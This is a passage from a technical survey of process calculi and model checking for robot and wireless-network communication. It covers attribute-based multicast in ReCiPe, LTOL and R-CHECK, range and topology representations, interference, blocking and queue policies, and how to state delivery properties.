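Here *lnk* holds the line's own multicast channel, A, and *stage* counts the stages of production. Suppose that the line needs two robots of each type and that three type-1 robots, R1, R2 and R3, are free. Recruitment of type 1 then runs as follows:

1. The line broadcasts *team* with the number 2 and the channel name A. R1, R2 and R3 all store both, which connects them to A.
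2. R1 joins. It broadcasts *form* with the number 1 to unassigned robots of its own type, so R2 and R3 now record that one place is left.
3. R2 joins and broadcasts *form* with the number 0. R3 clears its link, which disconnects it from A, and returns to waiting for work.
4. R1 and R2 carry out their individual tasks. Every step in ReCiPe is a message, so the model represents private work as a broadcast whose predicate is always false.
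5. When every robot connected to A is ready for stage 1, the line multicasts *assemble* on A. A second *assemble* completes the product and frees the robots.

The robots do the counting because a predicate cannot. Step 3 matters because a rejected robot that stayed connected to A would stall the assembly.

If no robots are free when the line broadcasts, no agent is connected to A. ReCiPe allows a multicast with no receivers, so the line would send both *assemble* messages and finish a product that no robot had worked on. If only one type-1 robot were free, the line would go ahead with an incomplete team. Anyone checking the model therefore needs a property that rules out these runs.

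### Specifying whom a message is for

Ordinary linear temporal logic describes states, but a ReCiPe message is part of a step between states. Abd Alrahman and Piterman's extension, LTOL, replaces the "next" operator with two operators that contain a description O of a message. The formula ⟨O⟩φ holds if the next message matches O and φ holds afterwards, while [O]φ holds if φ holds afterwards whenever the next message matches O.

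A description can mention the channel, the data, the sender and the predicate π. For π there are two quantifiers. •∃ requires that at least one assignment to the common variables allowed by π has some feature, and •∀ requires that all of them do. For example,

•∃(@type = t1) ∧ •∃(@type = t2) ∧ •∀(@type = t1 ∨ @type = t2)

matches a message meant for robots of types 1 and 2 and for no others. With it, a verifier can check that the line addresses exactly these types whenever it recruits for product 1.

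LTOL can also express the factory model's requirement that, after a *team* message requesting two type-1 robots, exactly two *form* messages go to type-1 robots before anyone uses channel A. A model with a single free type-1 robot violates this requirement because only one *form* message precedes the assembly.

These quantifiers describe the sender's intended recipients, not whether anyone received the message. A broadcast to idle type-1 robots satisfies •∃(@type = t1) even if the factory has no type-1 robots. To check that a robot received the message, the verifier has to refer to that robot's state after the step.

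Abd Alrahman and Piterman reason about intentions by grouping messages according to which descriptions in the formula they match. Two messages that match the same descriptions have the same effect on whether the formula holds, so their algorithm need not consider each of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible predicates over n Boolean common variables. There are 256 such predicates for three variables and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. An earlier algorithm needed space exponential in the number of common variables, which the grouping avoids.

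They proved that model checking LTOL is PSPACE-complete, so it can be done with memory polynomial in the size of the formula and of the system's symbolic description, though it may still take exponential time. Model checking ordinary linear temporal logic is also PSPACE-complete, so adding descriptions of senders' intentions does not raise the complexity class.

### R-CHECK

ReCiPe represents an agent as a set of logical predicates, which makes models hard to write. *R-CHECK* (Abd Alrahman, Azzopardi and Piterman, 2022) introduced a tool that lets users write agents in a form closer to a program, with send and receive commands, sequences, choices and loops. The tool turns each program into an automaton whose edges are commands, and stores the agent's current position in the automaton as an extra local variable. It then translates the whole system into a model for nuXmv, an existing symbolic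 model checker.

Their case study has three clients, a resource manager and three virtual machines, two of them high-performance. A client broadcasts a reservation to the other clients, which disconnect from the manager's channel. The manager forwards the client's request to a group of machines, and a free machine replies with the name of its private channel. The plausible property that an unassigned machine receiving a request can always offer a connection turned out to be false, because the other machine in the group may answer first.

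This version could check only ordinary temporal logic, with labels standing for commands. A label is true when a send is possible, even if the agent sends nothing. Abd Alrahman, Azzopardi and colleagues therefore added LTOL in *Language Support for Verifying Reconfigurable Interacting Systems*. For each message description in an LTOL formula, the tool adds a variable that records whether the latest message matched it. It can then rewrite ⟨O⟩φ as "in the next state, the variable for O is true and φ holds", which nuXmv can check. The extra variables enlarge the model, so the researchers suggest checking formulas one at a time.

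The same version can replay a counterexample as a sequence of messages, whereas nuXmv alone prints a sequence of states. However, if the system reaches a state with no outgoing transitions, the translated nuXmv model stays there forever, so a user who checks only safety properties may not notice that the agents are stuck.

The latest version, in *A compositional semantics for reconfigurable multi-mode interaction in R-CHECK* (Abd Alrahman, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2026), addresses messages that reach nobody. An agent that broadcasts a request gets stuck waiting for an answer if no provider exists, because it cannot tell a slow answer from one that will never come. One example is an AbC model in which clients propose to servers. A proposal sent before any server exists is lost, so the client tries again after a timeout. But if positive answers keep arriving after the timeout, the protocol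 makes no progress.

Their solution is a pair of commands, *get* and *supply*. An agent issues a get either to a named agent or to any agent that satisfies a predicate. It waits until such an agent has a matching supply, and the two exchange data in both directions in one step. The agent that found the crate could issue two gets for an idle robot nearby and learn one helper's name each time, without a counting protocol.

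Abd Alrahman and colleagues remodelled the client and server problem with these commands, using three clients and three servers. They specified that any unpaired client that tries to pair eventually has a partner, and that the pairings eventually stop changing. Progress still depends on having as many servers as clients.

The 2026 version also has a compositional semantics, with step rules for single agents and for combinations of them, and a Visual Studio Code extension that catches type errors before checking starts. The model checker still uses the predicate-based semantics, and the two semantics have not yet been proved equivalent. Neither ReCiPe nor R-CHECK yet supports creating agents during a run, which is a limitation for modelling robot groups that take on new members.

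### What attribute addressing assumes about the network

In both AbC and ReCiPe, the agents test the sender's predicate against their current states in the same step as the send. A real network can only approximate this, because a message takes time to arrive. The nearest practical equivalent is to attach the predicate to the message and have each robot test it on arrival. By then D may have taken another job, so that it ignores a request it accepted in the model, and C may have put down its item, so that it accepts a request it ignored in the model. A robot 4.5 metres away that drives off at 2 metres per second will be 5.5 metres away half a second later, outside the 5-metre limit.

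Delay can also break a protocol that is correct in the model. In the factory, suppose one place is left and R2 and R3 both know it. In ReCiPe, R2's *form* message reaches R3 in the same step in which R2 joins, so R3 cannot take the same place. Over a radio with a delay, R3 may join before it hears from R2. Each has then sent *form* with the number 0, and the team has three type-1 robots instead of two. Neither robot finds out, because the predicate addresses these messages to unassigned robots, and both robots are assigned by the time the messages arrive. The factory therefore violates the property that exactly two *form* messages come before the assembly, although the model satisfies it.

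A modeller can represent the delay by making a message's arrival at each receiver a separate step and applying the test at that step. This brings back the large state spaces of buffered channels, because the model has to record which robots have already processed each broadcast.

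## Range and location

A condition such as the finder's 5-metre limit only selects recipients, so a model needs separate notation to show which agents a radio can physically reach.

An agent's *location* is where it is, for example a point on a map or a room in a building. Its *range* is the set of agents that its messages can reach at a given moment, and the *topology* is the graph of who is in whose range. Range depends partly on location, but two robots a metre apart can be out of range of each other if a steel door separates them. Robots too far apart for a direct link can still exchange messages if others relay them. In field tests, *Wi-Fi HaLow (IEEE 802.11ah) for Long-Range Monitoring Links* (2026) measured a usable link at 901 metres with two fixed relays and at 1,110 metres with three, although the data rate at the farthest point fell from 0.73 to 0.47 megabits per second.

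The running example has three robots, A, B and C, in a line with 30 metres between neighbours and radios that carry 40 metres. A and C are 60 metres apart, so they can reach each other only through B. The 40-metre range is realistic, since the robots in *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) tended to lose their links at about 40 metres or more.

### Ways to write down who can hear whom

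| Representation | The line A, B, C | One agent hears another when |
|---|---|---|
| Range sets (AWN) | a:P:{b}, b:Q:{a, c}, c:S:{b} | it is in the sender's set |
| Coordinates and a radius (CMN) | positions 0, 30 and 60 m, radius 40 m | the distance is at most the radius |
| Groups (ω-calculus) | P:{g}, Q:{g, h}, S:{h} | they share a group |
| Nested places (ambients) | no direct form | they are inside the same boundary |
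| One graph for the network (GCWN) | edges (a, b) and (b, c) | an edge joins them |

**Range sets.** The Algebra for Wireless Networks (AWN) is the calculus that *A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* introduced. It writes a node as ip:P:R, where ip is the node's address, P is the process running on it and R is the set of addresses currently in its range. A step *connect*(b, c) adds c to b's set, and *disconnect*(b, c) removes it. The rule for sending copies the range into the label of the step:

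If P —broadcast(m)→ P′, then ip:P:R —R:\*cast(m)→ ip:P′:R.

Every other node takes part in the same step, receiving m if it is in R and missing it otherwise. A message to a chosen set D reaches the nodes in R ∩ D. A message to a single address has two continuations, depending on whether the address is in R, so the sender learns whether the message got through.

Range sets can describe any topology, but they do not contain positions. A robot in this model cannot test how close it is to a crate unless the modeller adds coordinates as ordinary data, and even then the model does not require the range to agree with the coordinates.

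**Coordinates.** The Calculus of Wireless Systems (CWS) gives each node a location l and a radius r, and a node at l′ receives its transmissions if the distance d(l, l′) is at most r. CMN does the same and also tags each node as mobile or stationary. Coordinates rule out some topologies that cannot occur in an open field. Suppose one robot has six others in range, and no two of the six are in range of each other. This is impossible on flat ground with equal radii, because two of the six must be within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the middle robot, so the distance between them is at most the radius. A range set, which lists the nodes in range, allows this topology. That is correct if, for example, the six robots are in separate rooms off a hallway and the seventh is in the hallway.

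Tracking agents' positions can make the number of states very large. Five robots on a ten-by-ten grid, one to a square, have about nine billion placements, while five agents with two-way links have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 topologies. A checker that works with coordinates therefore visits the same topology repeatedly.

In the ω-calculus, a node is a process with a set of groups, written P:G. Each group is a set of nodes that can all hear one another, and a node moves by joining and leaving groups. This notation is compact when robots cluster, but awkward when a single link breaks. If A, B and C share one group g and C drives out of A's range but not B's, C has to leave g, and B and C need a new group to keep their link. Links always work in both directions, because two nodes are linked by sharing a group. *Parameterized Verification of Safety Properties in Ad Hoc Network Protocols* (2011) built on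 this notation to study networks of any size, where movement affects which questions an algorithm can decide.

**Nested places.** The *ambient calculus* represents locations as nested boundaries, such as a robot in a room in a building. Fokkink and van Glabbeek explain that agents interact when they share a location within a common boundary, and that the calculus expresses security as the inability to cross a boundary. This suits locked rooms and firewalls but not overlapping radio cells, because each place has only one parent. B cannot be in A's room and C's room at once, so it would have to move between them to carry a message.

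*Bigraphs*, which Robin Milner developed, remove this restriction by representing location and connection separately, with one structure for nesting and another for links over the same agents. Developers can draw a protocol's steps as changes to a picture. Where location physically affects connection, the modeller has to write rules that keep the two structures consistent. Fokkink and van Glabbeek cite work that modelled part of a routing protocol for low-power sensor networks in bigraphs and used the model checker PRISM to search for routing loops.

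Other calculi represent the topology separately from the agents. Restricted Broadcast Process Theory labels each step with the topologies in which it is possible. GCWN, a calculus from *Modeling and Reasoning About Wireless Networks* (Liu and Jiang, 2017), attaches a single graph to the whole network. This makes it possible to prove a network equivalent to a specification with a different number of nodes, which is hard when every action belongs to a fixed location. However, GCWN's steps never change the graph, so its agents cannot move.

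### Relaying a message down the line

*A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* includes a toy forwarding protocol, demonstrated on two nodes. A node is either sending (X) or listening (Y), and a message mg(d, dip) carries data d and a destination dip:

- X(ip; d, dip) = broadcast(mg(d, dip)).Y(ip)
- Y(ip) = receive(m), and then, if dip = ip, deliver(d).Y(ip); otherwise X(ip; d, dip)

Suppose A has data for C, and B and C are listening. The network starts as a:X(a; d, c):{b} ∥ b:Y(b):{a, c} ∥ c:Y(c):{b}.

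1. A broadcasts. Its range is {b}, so B receives the message and C misses it.
2. B compares the destination with its own address, finds that they differ, and gets ready to forward.
3. B broadcasts. Its range is {a, c}, so both neighbours receive the message.
4. C recognises its own address and delivers the data.

The run continues after the data arrives because A has received its own message back. Since A is not the destination, it forwards the message to B, which forwards it to C, which delivers the data a second time, and the cycle repeats forever. The loop does not appear when A sends directly to B, so a designer who checked only two agents would miss it. AODV (Ad hoc On-Demand Distance Vector), a widely used routing protocol for wireless networks, avoids the problem for its route requests by giving each one a unique identifier, so that nodes can ignore requests they have already handled.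 If each message here also has a unique identifier, A ignores the returning copy and the run ends after one delivery.

### Movement as free choice or as chance

In AWN, *connect* and *disconnect* steps can happen at any time. The modeller can treat them as choices by the environment or as internal steps that no one controls. Either way, a property holds only if it is true for every possible sequence of connections and disconnections.

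In the repaired protocol, C may never get the data even if a path from A to C exists at every moment. This happens if, after A's first broadcast, C drives past B and A to the other end of the line, entering A's range before it leaves B's. If B forwards the message after C has left B's range, only A hears it, and A ignores it as a duplicate.

Searching a model in which nodes can move freely takes a lot of computation. Fokkink and van Glabbeek describe a SPIN analysis of a routing protocol on five nodes with general mobility. The researchers had to simplify the protocol and use an approximate search that covered roughly 98 percent of the states. Another study reached seven nodes by checking only a few chosen movement scenarios.

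The alternative is to attach probabilities to movement. In the *random walk* model, an agent keeps picking new directions, and in the *random waypoint* model it picks a destination, travels there and then picks another. One approach uses such a model to estimate how likely each link is to appear or disappear, and then discards the positions. If the two links in the line each work independently with probability 0.9, a message from A reaches C at the first attempt with probability 0.81, whereas a model based on free choice can show only that the message may fail to arrive.

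A probabilistic model of movement is useful if its probabilities are accurate. Fokkink and van Glabbeek report that the choice of mobility model significantly affects simulation results. *A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* describes a probabilistic analysis of AODV on changing topologies, which found that a well-known shortcoming occurred more often than expected. Checking only whether the fault is possible could not have shown this. A random walk is a poor model of robots that follow a delivery schedule or a human operator, though, and for them a proof that holds for all movements is safer.

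### Two-way and one-way links

CMN, the ω-calculus and several other calculi assume that if A can hear B, then B can hear A, but Restricted Broadcast Process Theory does not. AWN supports both one-way and two-way links. Its basic rules change one direction at a time, and optional rules make each *connect* or *disconnect* apply to both ends. The AODV model uses the optional rules.

The choice between one-way and two-way links matters whenever a protocol relies on replies. In AODV, a route request travels outwards from the source, and the reply returns along the same path in reverse. If C can hear B but B cannot hear C, the request reaches C but the reply is lost. A model with only two-way links excludes this run. Allowing one-way links also squares the number of possible topologies, because each pair of agents has four possible link states instead of two. For five agents, the number rises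 from 1,024 to 1,048,576.

### Interference

In most of the calculi so far, a broadcast is a single instantaneous step, so two broadcasts can never overlap, but real transmissions take time. *Interference* occurs when two transmissions on the same channel reach one receiver at the same time, and it usually destroys both messages. To model interference, a calculus must let a transmission span several steps. CWS uses one step to begin a transmission and another to end it.

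*Modelling MAC-Layer Communications in Wireless Systems* (Cerone, Hennessy and Merro, 2015) presents a calculus called CCCP, in which each value v takes δ_v time slots to send. The model records the value each channel is carrying and the number of slots remaining, t. Sending v on an idle channel sets the value to v and the remaining time to δ_v. Sending v on a busy channel replaces the value with an error and sets the remaining time to the larger of δ_v and t. In one example, a station starts a two-slot message, and another sends a one-slot message during the second slot. When the channel falls silent, the receiver gets an error instead of either message.

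The usual way to avoid collisions is *carrier sense multiple access* (CSMA), in which a device listens first and transmits only if the channel is quiet. CSMA does not help when A, B and C are in a line and A and C are out of each other's range. If A listens while C is transmitting to B, it hears nothing and transmits too, and both messages are lost at B. AWN leaves out interference on the grounds that CSMA makes collisions rare between two nodes within range of each other, but this reasoning does not apply to A and C.

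Wang and Lu (2013), in *A Timed Calculus for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, added movement. Their calculus, TCMN, gives each node a location, a radius and a channel, and has rules for nodes that move during a transmission. If the sender moves, receivers still within its radius continue receiving, receivers now outside it get an error, and nodes newly within it that are receiving something else suffer interference. Similar rules apply if a receiver moves.

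They used these rules to show that CSMA is not robust under mobility. Suppose node 1 is transmitting to node 2 while node 3 is transmitting to node 4 on the same channel. Node 3 listened before it started, but it was then too far from node 2 to interfere. If node 3 drives towards node 2 while still transmitting, node 2 loses the message it was receiving.

MACA/R-T, a protocol in which the two sides agree before any data is sent, does better. Every node has two channels of its own, one for receiving requests and one for transmitting. The sender sends a short request on the receiver's request channel, the receiver answers on its own transmitting channel, and the sender then sends the data on its own transmitting channel. Wang and Lu checked the nine combinations of request, answer and data that nodes 1 and 3 could be sending when node 3 moves, and found that the two nodes always use different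 channels, so the movement causes no interference. The same argument applies when a receiver moves.

This robustness is limited, because a receiver that drives out of its sender's range still loses the message. Wang and Lu also show that two requests sent to the same receiver at almost the same time can collide even when no node moves. The protocol needs two separate channels for every node, which is a demanding requirement for a large swarm.

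### Radio reach is not a disc

The most common objection to these models concerns the radius. Kotz, Newport and colleagues (2004), in *Experimental Evaluation of Wireless Simulation Assumptions*, listed six assumptions that simulation studies often made about radio:

- The ground has no hills or obstacles.
- Each radio covers a circle.
- Every radio reaches equally far.
- Links always work in both directions.
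- Reception is perfect up to some distance and absent beyond it.
- A simple formula gives the signal strength at any distance.

They tested most of these with 33 laptops that people carried around a field for over an hour. Each laptop broadcast a beacon with its GPS position every three seconds, and every laptop that heard one sent an acknowledgement. The chance of hearing a beacon fell gradually with distance, with no sharp cutoff. It also depended strongly on the angle between the two antennas. When a laptop did hear a beacon, the chance that its acknowledgement reached the sender was never much above 0.8, probably because of collisions. A simple law described the average signal strength but not the strength of individual beacons.

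These errors changed how well protocols appeared to perform. In the field, AODV delivered 42.3 percent of its packets. A simulation with random variation in signal strength gave 46.8 percent, while models with a sharp cutoff in range greatly overestimated the figure. The more accurate simulation still assumed flat ground, circular range and two-way links, so a model can be wrong in several respects and still give a useful answer. *Experimental Evaluation of Wireless Simulation Assumptions* (Newport, Kotz and colleagues, 2007), a revised journal version, examines how much realism is enough.

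Newer work on robots also uses more detailed models of range than a disc. *COSMO-Bench* (2025) analysed recorded traffic between robots and modelled each connection as a random event whose probability depends on distance, with nearby conversations sharing bandwidth. *Pogosim* (2025), a simulator for small swarm robots called Pogobots, uses measurements from real Pogobots to fit a message success rate that depends on the number of robots in the neighbourhood, how often they send and how long the messages are. *CoCoPlan* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the length of the path that obstacles block, so two robots on either side of a wall can be out of range at a distance at which they could communicate in the open.

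Losses also come in bursts. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) simulates each one-way link as switching between a good state and a bad one. With its settings, a link that loses 10 percent of messages overall has a 0.82 probability of losing the next message when it has just lost one. If a robot sends *halt* three times in quick succession over such a link, all three messages are lost about 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent if losses were independent.

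Disc models are still used. *Multi-Robot Distributed Optimization for Exploration and Mapping of Unknown Environments* (2025) gave its simulated robots a fixed communication distance of between 0.4 and 0.8 metres, and found that they collided more often at shorter distances.

### What a freely changing range set covers

This evidence counts heavily against coordinates with a radius, but much less against range sets. Each broadcast arrives at some set of agents, however irregular the radio's reach. In AWN with one-way links, the environment can change the sender's range to exactly that set just before the broadcast and change it again afterwards. The model's runs therefore include the effects of walls, antenna angles and bursts of loss, and the modeller does not have to describe any of them. As with the lossy rule, a safety property proved in the model holds for every pattern of reception,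 as long as the rest of the model is accurate.

AWN is unrealistic in at least one way, because a node that sends a message to a single address always knows whether it arrived. With real radios, the message can arrive and the acknowledgement get lost, so the sender wrongly concludes that the message failed. This is not rare, since the laptops' acknowledgements were lost at least a fifth of the time. To capture it, a modeller has to represent the acknowledgement as a separate message.

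This generality also enlarges the state space. The 33 laptops have 1,056 possible one-way links between them, which gives about 10³¹⁸ possible topologies, too many for any model checker to go through one at a time. A proof can cover them all if its invariant doesn't refer to the topology. The AWN proof that AODV never forms routing loops holds for any topology and any sequence of changes.

The other drawback is that the checker can report counterexamples that may never occur. In the run where C misses its message, C has to drive about 70 metres between A's broadcast and B's forwarding. This takes 35 seconds at 2 metres per second, but a working robot would forward the message in a fraction of a second. The checker reports the run anyway because the model has no clock, and an engineer has to decide whether it matters. It might if B can go to sleep or has a long queue.

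One remedy is to restrict movement. The ω-calculus lets a verifier check a model against invariants that constrain mobility, for example that C stays within B's range while a message is on its way. This removes the spurious run, but the proof then does not cover a robot that breaks the restriction in the field.

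## Blocking: when a sender has to wait

A range set specifies which agents a message can reach, but an agent in range may be busy when the message arrives. The model must therefore define whether the sender waits or continues without that receiver.

A send or receive *blocks* if the agent has reached it but cannot perform it until another agent is ready. A receive on an empty channel blocks until a message arrives, and in a handshake, whichever side is ready first has to wait. A send is *non-blocking* if no potential receiver can delay it.

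Blocking is different from deadlock and message loss. Suppose a controller has a job for a robot that is putting down a crate. If the controller waits two seconds and then hands over the job, the send blocked but caused no harm. If the robot is itself waiting for the controller to confirm the crate, neither can ever proceed, which is a deadlock. If the controller sends the message without waiting and the robot misses it, neither agent waits, but the job is lost.

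Models differ on what happens when a sender attempts a handshake and no receiver is ready. The manual page for Spin's *send* describes a handshake as an offer that another process must be able to accept immediately. If no process can, the offer counts as never made, and the sender stays in its current state. In *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024), the sender instead changes state alone and its message is lost.

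### Agents that accept every input

*An Introduction to Input/Output Automata* (Lynch and Tuttle, 1988) divides an agent's actions into inputs, outputs and internal actions. The agent controls when its outputs and internal actions happen, and its environment controls when the inputs happen. An agent is *input-enabled* if, for every state s and every input action π, it has a step (s, π, s′) to some state s′. The step may leave the state unchanged. Because an input-enabled agent can take any input in any state, it can never block another agent's output.

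One of their examples is a candy machine that stores the number of the last button pushed. If a customer pushes button 1 and then button 2 before any candy comes out, the second request replaces the first. Another machine accepts every push but never dispenses anything, so a customer who waits for a bar before pushing again waits forever. Input-enabledness therefore prevents blocked sends but not blocked receives.

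In CSP, a process can refuse an input to make its environment wait or to keep out unwanted inputs. Lynch and Tuttle's agents must accept every input. A specification can either let an agent behave arbitrarily after an unwanted input, in which case the correctness claim covers only environments that never send one, or require the agent to reply with an error message.

In Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger's *interface automata*, a component can still refuse an input by having no step for it in some state, but the refusal means that its users must not send that input then. Larsen, Nyman and Wasowski put such assumptions into a separate model of the environment, so that the component itself can stay input-enabled. In their example, a client has two possible inputs, *send* and *fail*, but the environment model allows only *send*, so the client's guarantees hold only where *fail* never occurs.

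### Two nodes that both want to broadcast

*A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* shows the effect of these choices with the forwarding protocol described earlier. As before, a node in state X is about to broadcast and a node in state Y is listening. Nodes a and b are in range of each other. Node a has data d for b, and b has data e for a, so both start in X:

a:X(a; d, b):{b} ∥ b:X(b; e, a):{a}

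Suppose first that every node in range must receive, as in AWN's basic rules. Node a can broadcast only if b receives in the same step. But b can only broadcast, which requires a to receive. Neither node can act, so the system deadlocks in its starting state. If the link breaks, both nodes can broadcast, but neither receives the other's message.

Suppose instead that a busy node ignores messages. If a goes first, the run is:

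1. X(a; d, b) ∥ X(b; e, a): a broadcasts d, and b ignores it because it is not listening.
2. Y(a) ∥ X(b; e, a): b broadcasts e, and a receives it.
3. Node a holds the message and b is in Y(b): a checks the address.
4. Node a delivers e.
5. Y(a) ∥ Y(b): both nodes wait for messages.

Node b never delivers d, and a no longer has a copy to send again. If b goes first, e is lost instead.

Finally, give each node a second process that does nothing but manage a queue and can always accept a message. With the queue's contents in square brackets, the run is:

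1. X(a; d, b), [ ] ∥ X(b; e, a), [ ]: a broadcasts d, which goes into b's queue.
2. Y(a), [ ] ∥ X(b; e, a), [d]: b broadcasts e, which goes into a's queue.
3. Y(a), [e] ∥ Y(b), [d]: each main process takes the message from its queue, checks the address and delivers the data.
4. Y(a), [ ] ∥ Y(b), [ ]: both nodes wait for messages.

The two nodes can interleave their work in step 3 in 20 ways, all with the same result. The table compares the three models when the link stays up.

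| Effect of a busy node | Reachable states | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|
| It holds up the sender | 1 | none |
| It ignores the message | 8 | exactly one of d and e |
| It stores the message in a queue | 19 | both |

The queue process passes messages to the main process by a handshake, so it has to wait until the main process is ready. This wait happens inside the receiving node, so it doesn't delay the sender.

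A queue can store only what the radio receives. A node with a single radio cannot receive while it transmits, so if a and b transmit at the same moment, both messages are lost despite the queues. AWN does not model this limitation.

### How a busy receiver discards a message

The rule for the second case is:

If M —broadcast(m)→ M′ and N has no step labelled receive(m), then M ∥ N —broadcast(m)→ M′ ∥ N.

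A companion rule lets M receive a message while N, which cannot receive it, stays unchanged. Unlike the lossy rule, these rules let an agent in range miss a message only if the agent isn't ready to receive it.

CBS, the bπ-calculus (a broadcast version of the pi-calculus), CBS# (an extension of CBS to mobile networks) and CWS all work this way, and AWN offers it as an option. The option makes no difference if every node is input-enabled (always ready to receive), because the rule then never applies. AWN's model of AODV uses queues instead. Modellers cannot use this solution in CBS# and CWS, because they cannot write a useful input-enabled node in either.

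The condition that N has *no* such step is a *negative premise*. CBS avoids it by adding an explicit step, N —discard(m)→ N, which exists exactly when N cannot receive m. A broadcast by M then combines with N's receive or discard step, one of which is always possible. In AWN's version, a process about to broadcast, deliver data or test a condition can discard any message. A process that offers a choice between two behaviours can discard a message only if both behaviours can, and a process about to receive cannot discard at all. Avoiding negative premises keeps the rules in a standard format for which general theorems guarantee that equivalence is a congruence.

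CWS labels the discard as a receive that changes nothing, so formally every node can accept every message. In the example, however, b still never delivers d. A verifier who relies on input-enabledness therefore has to check what an agent does with the messages it accepts.

Discards also complicate liveness proofs. *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* (2015) considers a process that broadcasts b₁, then b₂, and then stops. No other process can delay it, so b₂ should eventually happen. But if discards count as ordinary steps, the process has a run in which it broadcasts b₁ and then discards messages forever. Not counting discards as actions solves this. *Justness* (2019) confirms that the rules with and without negative premises produce the same steps when discards are left out.

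### Sending to one address

AWN's *conditional unicast* sends a message to a single address. In unicast(dip, m).P ▶ Q, the sender continues as P if the destination dip is in its range R. Otherwise, it takes an internal step and continues as Q.

In AWN, a process that sends a message to a single node continues as P if the message is delivered and as Q if it is not. This choice models an acknowledgement. In Wi-Fi, a device that receives a message addressed to it returns a short confirmation, and a sender that receives none can conclude that the transmission failed. Broadcasts get no confirmation, so AWN's broadcast has only one continuation. The AODV routing standard leaves acknowledgements to the link layer below it, and AWN likewise builds the outcome into the send. In the AODV model, if a node cannot pass on a route reply, Q marks the routes through the missing neighbour as invalid and notifies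 the nodes that relied on them.

The sender can continue as Q only when the destination is out of range, so if the destination is in range but busy, AWN's basic rules make the sender wait. With the discard option, the sender continues as P even though the destination ignored the message. A protocol that treats P as proof of receipt is then wrong in the model. Modellers who use conditional unicast should therefore give every node a queue.

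### Waiting for the whole team

In ReCiPe, a multicast waits until every agent listening to its channel can receive, but a broadcast never waits. Abd Alrahman and Piterman proved that if an agent can broadcast, no set of other agents can prevent it.

In the factory example, suppose R1 has finished its task and R2 has not. R2 does not satisfy the predicate @rdy = 1, so the line cannot multicast *assemble* yet. R2's work consists of broadcasts, which no other agent can block. When R2 finishes, the line can send the multicast.

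If the line used a broadcast instead, R2 would discard the first *assemble* and the line would move on to stage 2. R1 could then receive both *assemble* messages, and the line would finish a product without R2's part. Here blocking enforces the safety property that no assembly starts before the team is ready.

The drawback is that one robot can stop the whole team. If R2 breaks down while connected to the channel, the line waits forever. The designer could add a timeout after which the line stops waiting for the team, but the robots then need to be told that it has stopped. Otherwise R1 may keep waiting for an *assemble* message that never comes, much as the server in the first example was left holding a reply after the client timed out.

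### What happens when a queue is full

AWN's queues have no size limit, but real ones do. Let w be the contents of a queue with capacity k, oldest message first. If an agent P sends m when the queue already holds k messages, there are three common policies:

- *Block*: there is no step, and P waits until the receiver takes a message.
- *Drop*: (P, w) → (P′, w). P moves on and m is lost.
- *Overwrite*: (P, x·u) → (P′, u·m). P moves on, and m joins the queue in place of the oldest message x.

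The right policy depends on what the messages mean. For a queue that holds one message, the table covers the earlier example of *go* then *halt* and a task in which the controller sends a robot to fetch crate 1 and then crate 2.

| Policy | States for *go*, *halt* | Outcome of *go*, *halt* | Outcome of the crate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 5 | ends up stopped | fetches both |
| Drop | 7 | may keep moving | may never fetch crate 2 |
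| Overwrite | 6 | ends up stopped | may never fetch crate 1 |

Overwriting suits commands and sensor readings, where a newer message makes the older one obsolete. It is the default in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. It doesn't suit a queue of jobs, because an overwritten job would never be done. Blocking loses no messages, but a slow robot can delay a controller that also manages other robots, and agents that send to one another's full queues can deadlock.

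In SPIN, a send to a full buffered channel blocks by default. With the option -m, the send succeeds but the message is lost. The option covers every buffered channel in the model, so a modeller who needs different policies for different queues has to write them into the model. For example, to overwrite the oldest message, the sender can test whether the channel is full, remove that message and add its own in one indivisible step.

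Data61 (2017), an Australian research organisation, used the option in a SPIN model of a lock. The model represents the lock's notification mechanism as a channel that holds one message and drops any others. Under SPIN's default policy, a process sending a second notification while the channel was full would have to wait, so the checker would never explore a run in which a notification was lost.

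If the real queue drops messages, a model that keeps the default of blocking misses every failure caused by a lost message and may report deadlocks that the real system cannot reach. It helps to check first whether any agent in the model ever tries to send to a full queue. If none does, all three policies give the same behaviour as a queue with no limit.

That check depends on the model's assumptions about who sends. Fokkink and van Glabbeek describe an analysis of OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), a widely used routing protocol, in which a model checker for C programs found an attack that fills a node's buffer with fake messages. A queue that never fills up when every agent follows the protocol may still fill up when one does not, and the effect of the attack then depends on the policy for full queues. Blocking delays honest senders, dropping loses their new messages, and overwriting erases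 those already in the queue.

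## Delivery: stating and proving that messages arrive

A message may never arrive because a queue is full, the radio loses it, or its destination drives away. No mobile system can guarantee that every message eventually arrives. If robot A submits a message for C, and C leaves everyone's range for good, the message cannot arrive whatever protocol the robots run. Requiring every message to arrive therefore doesn't help anyone choose between protocols, because every protocol fails. A useful requirement has to state the conditions under which a message should arrive.

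### Building a property that a protocol could satisfy

For a network with fixed links, *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* states delivery in its plainest form: always, if the network accepts a message, it eventually hands that message over at the destination. Movement can defeat this in two ways. There may be no path to the destination when the message enters the network, or the path may break before the message gets through. *A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* adds a condition for each:

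AG((oip:newpkt(d, dip) ∧ connected\*(oip, dip)) ⇒ AF(disconnect(\*, \*) ∨ dip:deliver(d)))

The parts have the following meanings:

- AG stands for "on all runs, always", so the rest of the formula has to hold in every state that the network can reach.
- *oip:newpkt(d, dip)* is the step in which a client at the node oip submits data d for the node dip. The formula treats a step as a fact that is true in the state just after it.
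- *connected\*(oip, dip)* holds if there is a chain of nodes from oip to dip, each in range of the one before.
- AF stands for "on all runs, eventually".
- *disconnect(\*, \*)* is the breaking of a link between any two nodes.
- *dip:deliver(d)* is the step in which the destination hands the data to its own client.

In words, if a client submits a packet while a path to the destination exists, either the packet arrives or some link breaks. The formula does not specify a route, and it still requires delivery when new links form but none break. In the earlier run where C drives from one end of the line to the other between two broadcasts, C's link to B breaks, so the run no longer counts as a failure.

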